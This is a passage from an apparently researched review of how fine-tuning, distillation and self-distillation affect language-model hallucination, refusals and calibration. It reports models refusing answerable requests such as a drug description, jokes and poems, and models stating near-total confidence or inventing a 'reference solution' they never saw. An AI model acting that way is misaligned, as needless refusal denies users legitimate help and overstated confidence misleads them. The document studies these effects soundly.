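| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%. It cut false claims by more than three quarters but also halved the number of true ones. The FActScore column exaggerates the gain, because this version of the metric counts a refusal as fully supported, and Recall Rewrite's model refused half of the requests. The method also worked on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from another developer, where the share of supported claims rose from 37.3% to 47.3% and the number of refusals rose from 3 to 120.

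Even the rise to 56.2% is partly due to refusals, because Recall Rewrite's model declined to write about the people who were harder to get right. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the original responses averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so about 49% of its claims were true. Recall Rewrite's model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56%. So about 12 of the 20 points come from declining to write about people the other model mostly got wrong, and about 8 from more accurate biographies of the rest.

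The number of refusals in the training data also matters a lot. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but reduced the refusals from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies and the share of supported claims was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. UNIT-cut may therefore be the clearer evidence that unknown claims in the training data lead to false claims in the output, because its model almost never refused and made as many true claims as the model trained on the original responses, but about a third fewer false ones.

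For biographies, the refusals were well placed. Recall Rewrite's model refused to write about 248 people whom the other model had described. For 224 of them, less than 40% of the other model's claims were true, and the other model was mostly right about only one person, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. But Recall Rewrite's model also refused prompts it could have answered. On WildHalu, a test with 500 entities from many fields, it refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 of the other model's claims about the drug were true. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of those 30 asked for jokes, poems and the like.

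UnknownBench mixes answerable questions with questions that are about invented things or rest on false premises. Recall Rewrite's model refused more of the unanswerable questions, but the published precision and recall imply that it also refused roughly twice as many answerable ones on all three parts of the test. On the worst part, it refused 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%.

### Changing only the share of known claims

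The methods in the table differ in much more than how many unknown claims they leave in, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They used the same prompts, 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses each time, and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the 1,777 responses.

| Known claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
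|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

With only known claims, the share of supported claims was about 12 points higher. But the results with 50% and 0% known claims barely differ, which doesn't look like the straight line that Gekhman and colleagues found. A small share of unknown claims may cause most of the damage, in which case removing half of the unknown claims would help little. Without a measurement between 50% and 100%, we cannot tell where the improvement begins.

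The share of known claims can't be the only factor. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the original responses were known, yet the model trained on those responses reached only 36.0%, less than the model whose training responses contained no known claims. The original dataset was larger, had no added refusals and had not been rewritten by GPT-5 mini, and any of these could explain the difference. The three versions in the controlled experiment also differed in length, from 16.5 claims per response at 100% known to 12.6 at 0%. Becker and colleagues ran this experiment on only one base model.

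All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but one later refused 214 biographies and another only 4. A likely reason is that refusals teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the other training responses stay within that knowledge. If the model is also trained on confident answers full of facts it does not know, not knowing something no longer predicts a refusal.

### Does fine-tuning damage facts already stored?

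Another explanation is that learning new facts overwrites old ones, rather than teaching the model to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue for this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), and Gekhman also led the 2024 experiment. In the new study, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on other facts it had known well. That accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed stable when they left the unknown facts out.

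One experiment separated overwriting from guessing by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown and the model learned both completely, so a general habit of guessing should have reduced its accuracy on real places equally. But with a million new facts, the realistic names reduced that accuracy by up to 39 points, and the identifiers by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for two mixtures of names and random tokens, and 2.1 for identifiers. The loss was larger the more similar the names were to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning.

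Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Suppose that training teaches the model a new fact, with subject representation $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$. For an old subject with representation $k_{\text{old}}$, the score of any candidate answer $y$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

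where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the two answers, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. The first inner product measures how strongly the update favors answer $y$, and the second how much the two subjects overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so it does little damage.

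If this is right, a model should be able to learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts only, then continued training on all the facts while penalizing departures from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it had without the penalty.

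Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found similar damage in small models trained on invented biographies. Within a few hundred steps, fine-tuning on new people erased much of what a model had stored about the old ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in helped only partly. Models can also forget when the training facts are not entirely unknown. When Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts it partly knew, about a fifth of the facts it had known well dropped to a lower category, although some of that drop was noise in the test.

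### Which results tell the two explanations apart

If fine-tuning damages stored facts, the model should fail questions it used to answer correctly. If it teaches guessing, the model should refuse less often and give more wrong answers about things it never knew.

The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% on well-known facts is strong evidence of damage, and so is the contrast between names and identifiers. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known at least weakly, and they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. They have good evidence about why models lose old facts, but did not measure whether models become more willing to answer questions outside their knowledge. The contrast between names and identifiers may not rule out a habit of guessing either, because a habit learned on random identifiers might not carry over to real cities.

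The strongest evidence for guessing is the refusal counts of 214, 13 and 4 in the controlled experiment. Forgetting would not explain the drop, since a model that has lost facts should, if anything, refuse more. The preference experiment by Lin and colleagues also supports guessing. Before preference training, the model fine-tuned on the document-aided biographies averaged 13.5 correct and 23.7 incorrect claims per biography. Afterwards it averaged 12.7 and 34.9. It lost few correct claims and added many false ones, which looks more like learning to supply details it doesn't have than like forgetting.

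Other results fit both explanations. For example, replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" removes the new facts that could overwrite old ones and also teaches the model to abstain.

Both effects are probably real, and they need different remedies. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues use protects old facts while the model keeps learning answers it didn't know, so there is little reason to expect it to stop the guessing. Removing unknown claims from the training data should help with both, but then the model learns no new facts and may refuse to answer too often.

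Neither false claims nor refusals measure confidence directly. None of the fine-tuning experiments with ordinary language models had the learner estimate how likely its answers were to be right. If a reader took every claim in the biographies as certain, the overconfidence gap would be 64 points for the model trained on the original responses and 44 for the Recall Rewrite model. But a model that makes fewer false claims could still be just as overconfident about each claim it makes.

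Zucchet and colleagues come closest to measuring confidence. If a model knows nothing about a person, its best prediction is to give each birthplace or employer a probability equal to its frequency in the data. Their models did worse than this on people they had never seen, because they put too much probability on wrong answers. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but still overconfident. The overconfidence began as soon as the models started to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning, so a learner's token probabilities may be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects before it copies a supervisor.

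## Does a small model inherit the calibration of the large model it copies?

A small model often inherits the large model's calibration if it learns from the large model's probabilities and not just its answers. The student usually ends up calibrated if its teacher is, even when the student is far smaller, and overconfident if its teacher is overconfident. But some training settings prevent this, and a few students are better calibrated than their teachers. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, whose confidence is the probability they give to the class they choose, so it is relevant to token confidence, not stated confidence.

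### What a soft target adds to a label

A label for a photo of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 1 and every other class 0. *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a soft target of 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% truck. A student can learn from this that the photo is slightly ambiguous and looks more like a dog than a truck. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who formalized distillation in 2015, called this extra information dark knowledge.

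Developers can sharpen or soften such targets with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score (logit) for class $i$, then

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so it affects a model's confidence but not its accuracy. If a teacher's logits are all twice as large as they should be, it will output the first row when the second would be right, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 corrects the error exactly. Too high a temperature gives the dog and the truck almost equal probabilities.

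Whether the student inherits the teacher's calibration depends on whether the temperature is applied to both models or only to the teacher. The standard method divides both models' logits by the same $T$ during training, then runs the student at a temperature of 1. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have the same logits up to an additive constant, so it would reproduce the teacher's original probabilities, including any miscalibration, whatever $T$ was. If developers soften only the teacher's probabilities, the student learns to output the softened ones. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) found this pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The students' expected calibration error (ECE) was almost identical to their teachers' when both models were scaled, but the students were generally better calibrated than their teachers when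 only the teacher was scaled.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

In 2019, Cho and Hariharan found that as a teacher grows, its student improves at first and then gets worse, a problem known as capacity mismatch. Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with teacher assistants. A model of intermediate size learns from the large teacher and then teaches the small student, so neither step spans the full difference in size.

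Larger teachers are more accurate but tend to be worse calibrated, and Fan and colleagues argue that the poor calibration is what harms the student. They propose that assistants help by being better calibrated than the original teacher. With a ResNet-110 teacher and a ResNet-14 student (image networks with 110 and 14 layers), the largest of three assistants had an ECE of 0.092 and produced a student with 69.0% accuracy. The smallest had an ECE of 0.099, and its student reached 68.1%. But the assistants differed in both size and calibration, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered.

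Their experiment with shorter training is a little more informative. A teacher trained for 100 passes over the data was less accurate than a fully trained one (75.6% against 76.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.035 against 0.052). Its student was slightly more accurate, at 71.95% against 71.71%. The direction of the difference fits their account, though a quarter of a point could easily be noise.

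Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found stronger correlations in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, where they distilled 17 teachers into each of two students on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variance in accuracy for one student and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each group. But the 17 teachers also differed in architecture, so something else about the better-calibrated ones may have made them good teachers.

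### Is the teacher's miscalibration the cause?

Adjusting a teacher's temperature can change its calibration without changing its accuracy. Fan and colleagues varied the temperature for several pairs of models, and the table gives some of their results for ResNet-110 and ResNet-14. The last column uses a loss based on the correlation between the teacher's and student's probabilities across classes, which doesn't require the student to match exact values.

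| Temperature | Teacher's ECE | Student accuracy, KL loss | Student accuracy, correlation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 66.0% | 67.2% |

With the KL loss, the rank correlation between the teacher's ECE and the student's accuracy was −0.76 for this pair, and −0.92 and −0.99 for two others. But the best student did not come from the temperature with the lowest ECE in any of the three. For this pair, it came from a teacher with an ECE of 0.27. Above a temperature of about 1.5, the teacher is underconfident, so most of the correlation comes from very underconfident teachers, whereas Fan and colleagues blame overconfidence for capacity mismatch. Because they scaled both models, a student that matched its teacher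 perfectly would have learned the same probabilities at every temperature. Changing the temperature affected both the teacher's calibration and which of the student's errors the loss penalized most.

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner test by softening only the teacher's outputs, with an extra temperature of 1.5. Student accuracy rose in 10 of 11 pairs on CIFAR-100, by 0.13 to 2.17 percentage points, and fell by 0.16 points in the other. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photos, the small network MobileNet scored 68.9% without a teacher, 68.6% with an ordinary teacher and 71.6% with a softened one.

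They explain the gain by treating an overconfident target as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the plain label:

$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the overconfidence, and $y$ is the correct label because a teacher usually gets its own training examples right. If the loss gives weight $\lambda$ to the teacher and $1-\lambda$ to the labels, the calibrated probabilities receive a weight of $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, their setting for CIFAR-100, overconfidence of $k = 0.5$ reduces that weight from 0.9 to 0.45. Plain labels then make up the other 0.55 of the student's training target.

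This makes a good case that overly sharp targets hurt a student, but not that calibration itself is what matters. In one teacher-student pair, softening raised the teacher's adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still improved. Kim and colleagues also found that slightly underconfident teachers worked well, and they suggest that such teachers offset the labels, which are always 100% confident. Soft targets may instead help by keeping the student from fitting its training examples too closely. Calibration also can't be sufficient, because a teacher that predicted the overall class frequencies for every photo would be perfectly calibrated but would teach the student nothing about photos.

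Another possible explanation is the loss function. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Dark Knowledge and Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, point out that KL divergence matches values but does not directly preserve the order of the classes. Because probabilities sum to one, raising one lowers the others, and a small student may rank the classes differently from its teacher. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since the best student had a teacher with an ECE of 0.57.

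The strongest evidence against miscalibration as the general cause of capacity mismatch comes from language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. Their teachers were very well calibrated on the next token, with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006 at all seven sizes they checked, but capacity mismatch appeared anyway. Better teachers were harder to match, and beyond some point, improving the teacher made the student worse. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. They attribute the mismatch to a difference in learning capacity,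 which includes how easily each model can be trained as well as its size. Miscalibration may still worsen the mismatch in image classifiers.

### A calibrated teacher's student can still become overconfident

Busbridge and colleagues also checked the calibration of a student with 198 million parameters. When it learned from the teacher's full distribution, it was well calibrated on real text, even with much larger teachers, as the earlier argument about averaging predicts. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives a word a 90% probability in half of certain contexts and 10% in the other half, and the student can't tell the two halves apart. The student learns to give the word 50% in all of them, and the word does follow half of the time. The student is less accurate and discriminates less well than the teacher, but it is still calibrated. So a capacity gap doesn't necessarily make a student's token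 confidence too high.

By contrast, students that learned only which token the teacher ranked first were overconfident on real text. If the teacher gives a token 60%, the target becomes 100%, so the student becomes nearly certain of a token that follows only 60% of the time. These students were well calibrated as predictors of the teacher's first choice, which is what they had learned to predict. Their ECE on real text was lower with larger teachers, presumably because a larger teacher's first choice is right more often. More training data worsened their calibration but improved that of students that saw the full distribution.

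The same reasoning should apply to distillation from text. A teacher that samples at a temperature of 1 produces each word as often as its probabilities imply, so the student can recover those probabilities over many examples. If the teacher always chooses its most probable word, the alternatives never appear in the training text. Students trained on such text, including reasoning traces, will probably be more overconfident.

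### An overconfident teacher of algebra

Chat models are often much less well calibrated than the teachers in that study. The overconfident teacher and student described earlier, from *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a model with 86 million parameters. Both were tested on algebra word problems with five options each. The same paper also trained a probe to predict the correct option from the teacher's internal activity, then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's outputs.

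| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | +29.8 points |
| Student taught by the teacher's outputs | 48% | 26.6% | +21.4 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | +1.7 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | +6.1 points |

The probe-taught student's gap is less than a third of the ordinary student's. Nearly all of the improvement comes from lower confidence, since accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Both students scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The probe had also learned from correct answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the teacher's internal activity from the benefit of those answers. Fine-tuning the teacher on the same training set raised its accuracy to 52.3%, but its student reached only 27.8%. The published comparison does not give that student's confidence.

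A model can be miscalibrated even when its mean confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a student has 50% confidence on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, and is right 35% of the time on both. Its overconfidence gap is zero, but its ECE is 0.15, and its confidence doesn't help a user judge which answers are more likely to be right. The probe-taught student may have errors of this kind that its 6-point gap doesn't reflect.

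### Changing the signal instead of the student

Softening the teacher is the simplest remedy, and it provides direct evidence that the student inherits the teacher's overconfidence. In one pair that Kim and colleagues examined, it reduced the overconfident part of the teacher's ECE from 0.112 to 0.024, and the student's fell from 0.111 to 0.029. In another pair, the teacher's fell from 0.093 to 0.012, but the student's fell only from 0.169 to 0.085, so much of that student's overconfidence was its own. A single temperature rescales every answer in the same way, so it can't add uncertainty about particular questions where the teacher had none, for instance because it had access to the solutions.

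Softening can also reduce accuracy. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) reports this trade-off and uses data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. Mixup, one form of augmentation, blends two pictures into one. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained students to match their teachers' probabilities on blended pictures, which were not in the teachers' training data. On CIFAR-100, a student trained without a teacher had an ECE of 0.142. Students trained with a teacher had the following results.

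| Teacher | Teacher's overconfidence gap | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, ordinary distillation | Student's ECE, with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 points | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 points | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 points | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 points | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |

Ordinary distillation removed more than half of the calibration error before mixup was added, although Medina and colleagues call mixup the main source of the improvement. Mixup then helped with three of the four teachers. With ResNet152V2, the student ended up better calibrated than its teacher and more accurate (84.1% against 82.6%). ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident, its students were too, and mixup made their calibration slightly worse. The effect of temperature also depended on the teacher. Raising it from 2 to 10 lowered the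 ECE of ResNet152V2's student from 0.050 to 0.037 and its accuracy by 0.6 points, but raised the ECE of ConvNeXt-Tiny's student from 0.036 to 0.067. Medina and colleagues applied the temperature to both models, but the setting still matters because a small student never matches its teacher perfectly. Developers therefore need to know whether a teacher is overconfident or underconfident before they soften its predictions.

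Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, tried to add doubt only where it was warranted. They first fine-tuned the teacher with a reward for spreading its probability on examples it got wrong or was unsure about. Then, wherever its first choice was still wrong, they moved probability from that choice to the right answer. They moved the smaller of half the wrong answer's probability and 70% of its lead over the right one. If the teacher gives a photo of a cat 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% truck, the limits are 30 and 21 points, so the target becomes 39% dog, 51% cat and 10% truck.

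For a small text classifier, this raised average accuracy on five tests from 88.2% with ordinary distillation to 92.5%. But over all answers, the new method had a higher ECE than three rival methods on all five tests. On a set of banking queries it scored 0.359, against 0.039 for the best rival, because its student had become strongly underconfident. The main comparison gives ECE for wrong answers only, where the new method scored 0.28 on the banking queries and the rivals scored 0.75 to 0.86. Accuracy on wrong answers is zero by definition, so this number is just the mean confidence on them, and a student can lower it by being less confident about everything. The new method did improve discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.83 for ordinary distillation. That improvement may outweigh the higher ECE, since general underconfidence is easier to correct afterwards than poor discrimination.

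A teacher's uncertainty may also be a reason to ignore it. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) presents CaRE-KD, a method that uses forward KL on tokens where the teacher is at least as confident as the student and reverse KL on the others. It also skips an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. To estimate uncertainty, it runs each model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. It compares each model's uncertainty with that model's own past, so it may skip an update even when the teacher is more certain than the student. This could happen if the teacher's uncertainty is 0.2 where 0.1 is normal for it, and the student's is 0.5 where 0.6 is normal.

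CaRE-KD scored 73.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while the best rival method scored 72.2%. But skipping lowered the average score for following instructions in all five pairs of models when combined with plain forward KL. It also lengthened training by about 42% on instruction data and 170% on code.

Sengupta and colleagues describe the resulting students as better calibrated, but their main results do not compare confidence with accuracy. Those results show that the students' predictions vary much less than the teacher's when parts of the network are switched off. On one set of instructions, mean disagreement was 0.077 for the student and 0.52 for the teacher. A student that gives the same wrong answer every time would also score low on this measure. Their theoretical result shows that a student which converges to its teacher ends up with the teacher's level of uncertainty, so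 it is well calibrated only if the teacher was.

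## What happens when the teacher has seen the answer and the student has not?

An information gap is easiest to study in self-distillation with privileged context, where one model is both teacher and student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) points out that the two share all their weights, so they differ only in context.

### How a model becomes its own teacher

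*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) as a way to learn from expert examples without losing older skills. The student reads a question and writes an answer. The teacher reads the same question, followed by an expert's answer and a request to respond in its own way. Training then moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, as in other on-policy distillation.

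A teacher that has seen the answer can perform much better than a student that has not. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no expert. The student tries each question several times and a verifier checks the attempts. The teacher sees a successful attempt, or an error message if there is one, and rescores what the student wrote. On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers.

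Both papers define their training objective with reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL, and Hübotter and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, because it made training more stable. The choice of divergence affects confidence.

### Three propositions about the information gap

Zhang and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows mathematically from this kind of training. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the hidden context, $\mu(x)$ the student's chance of answering correctly and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's.

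Their first proposition is the one mentioned earlier, that no function of the question alone can reproduce $\mu_T$ if the context is informative. They add that the best available guess, measured by squared error, is the student's own success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(x,z) \mid x] = \mu(x)$$

The second concerns entropy, written $H$, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If $A$ is the text of an answer, then

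$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the amount that the context reveals about the answer. The teacher is therefore less uncertain on average than anyone who has only the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching such a teacher forces the student's probabilities to become artificially sharp, which they call entropy collapse.

The third starts from the fact that developers choose contexts that help. If the context never lowers the expected chance of success and sometimes raises it, then on average

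$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)] > 0$$

so a student that adopts the teacher's confidence will be too optimistic.

The third proposition follows almost immediately from its assumption, but it describes the real problem best. It also limits the first, which requires the teacher's success rates to average out to the student's, because they don't when the contexts are helpful. In the tool example, the teacher succeeds every time, so a student could predict the teacher's success perfectly from the question alone by always saying 100%, but this would overstate the student's own success rate by 58 points.

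The second proposition is the doubtful one. The equation is correct, but it describes the teacher, and extending it to the student depends on a claim about training that the proof doesn't establish.

### Does a very certain teacher make the student certain?

Suppose a student cannot tell a group of questions apart. The hidden solution points to answer A in 70% of them and to B in 30%, and the teacher gives the indicated answer a probability of 0.99. The student has to choose one distribution for the whole group. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) works out the best choice for each direction of KL. If $q_z$ is the teacher's distribution after reading solution $z$, then

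$$p_{\text{forward}}(v) = \sum_z P(z)\, q_z(v), \qquad p_{\text{reverse}}(v) \propto \prod_z q_z(v)^{P(z)}$$

Forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average of the teacher's distributions, and reverse KL leads it to their geometric average, rescaled to add up to one. The ordinary average gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, which is how often A is right. The geometric average gives A odds of 99^(0.7 − 0.3), or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86.

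| Solutions pointing to A | Teacher's probability for the indicated answer | Student's probability for A, forward KL | Student's probability for A, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

So sharpening isn't inevitable, because forward KL never pushes the student beyond the true frequency. Reverse KL can, by an amount that depends on how certain the teacher is and how lopsided the solutions are. When the solutions are evenly split, neither pushes the student beyond the true frequency, however certain the teacher is.

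*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme version of the even split. A response is a string of bits and counts as correct if all of them are equal. The teacher always succeeds because it knows a hidden random bit and repeats it. The student can't see that bit, and under forward KL its best policy is to keep flipping a fair coin at every position. Training therefore makes the student neither more accurate nor more certain, and with ten bits it succeeds about once in 500 tries.

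Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, use essentially the same entropy inequality as Zhang and colleagues but draw the opposite conclusion. The entropy of an average of several distributions is at least as high as the average of their entropies. A student that learns the averaged distribution under forward KL should therefore be less certain than its teacher.

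In actual training, however, each update pulls the student toward the teacher's distribution for one particular solution, not toward the average over solutions. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show that these pulls cancel in expectation but argue that they may not do so over a training run, because each update starts from where the last one ended. The student may then learn to guess the hidden solution from the question. One of their trained models wrote that "the reference solution" contradicted its calculation, although it had no reference solution. Such remarks became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder form, in which students opened answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

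Yang and colleagues also compared this setup with one in which a separate teacher saw only the question. The distance between that teacher and its student fell steadily. With the privileged teacher, the distance dropped for a few steps and then stopped falling, as one would expect if the student cannot learn the part of the teacher's behavior that depends on the solution.

### What happens to token probabilities in practice

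There is evidence for both sharpening and its opposite. According to *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), putting a solution in the prompt cut a model's average token entropy by about 43%. Training with SDPO, a self-distillation method, lowered the student's entropy when it worked without the solution, whereas training with GRPO raised it. Self-distillation also shortened the students' reasoning.

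Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *E²-OPSD*, observed the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B. With forward KL and a teacher that had the reference solution, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. Hossain and colleagues also saw the student's entropy rise, to 0.70 under ordinary training of this kind, but only to 0.49 when they trained on attempts that had ended in a correct answer.

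These results fit the two formulas, but they don't isolate the effect of KL direction. SDPO's teacher changes during training, while the teachers in the forward-KL experiments stayed fixed, and the contexts differed too. The forward-KL experiments also capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. The cap affects tokens the teacher favors more than the student does, and Hossain and colleagues prove that it removes the teacher's upward pull on those tokens. The cap might therefore explain some of the drift away from the teacher.

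A teacher that has read the solution can still be uncertain, because it has to continue from whatever the student wrote, and a mistake there leaves it unsure how to proceed. Hossain and colleagues measured a teacher entropy of 0.46 on attempts without a verified answer and 0.30 on attempts with one.

They also measured where the solution helps by cutting off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts partway and letting it continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the right one 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The information gap was therefore ten times as large on failed attempts (40 percentage points versus 4), so confidence copied from the teacher would be most misplaced there.

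### Stated confidence doesn't need sharpening

When the teacher favors A after one solution and B after another, averaging keeps some of the student's uncertainty. This may fail for stated confidence, because the teacher may write the same number after every solution. If it gives "Confidence: 1.0" a probability of 0.99 whether the solution points to A or to B, the ordinary and geometric averages are both 0.99. The student then learns to state total confidence under either direction of KL, even if its token probabilities for A and B remain at 70% and 30%. This is Gao's argument about the supervisor that never says "I'm not sure", except that the teacher here has an answer key rather than expertise.

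Zhang and colleagues' prompts make such copying likely. The expert answer that the SDFT teacher reads ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0". In their example SDPO prompt, the successful attempt ends with the model's own stated confidence, 0.8. Their SDFT results therefore combine the effects of seeing a solution and seeing a perfect confidence score. Deleting the score but keeping the solution would separate the two effects.

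### Did distillation make the models more overconfident?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-option chemistry questions and on choosing software tools. The table gives stated confidence, and its last column shows discrimination, measured by strict pairwise ranking, which gives no credit for ties.

| Model and task | Training | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Strict pairwise ranking |
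|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | None | 89.7% | 31.0% | +58.7 points | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | +48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | +12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen, tools | None | 97.1% | 64.7% | +32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 99.6% | 67.6% | +32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 97.3% | 66.2% | +31.1 | 0.504 |
| Olmo, science | None | 83.1% | 33.8% | +49.3 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 88.2% | 45.2% | +43.0 | 0.397 |
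| | SDPO | 94.9% | 63.0% | +31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo, tools | None | 91.1% | 54.4% | +36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 98.1% | 67.6% | +30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 98.5% | 68.0% | +30.5 | 0.494 |

After distillation, mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them shrank every time. This contradicts the paper's claim that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and expands the gap. On science, the untrained Qwen model was the most overconfident of all, stating 90% confidence while scoring only six points above random guessing.

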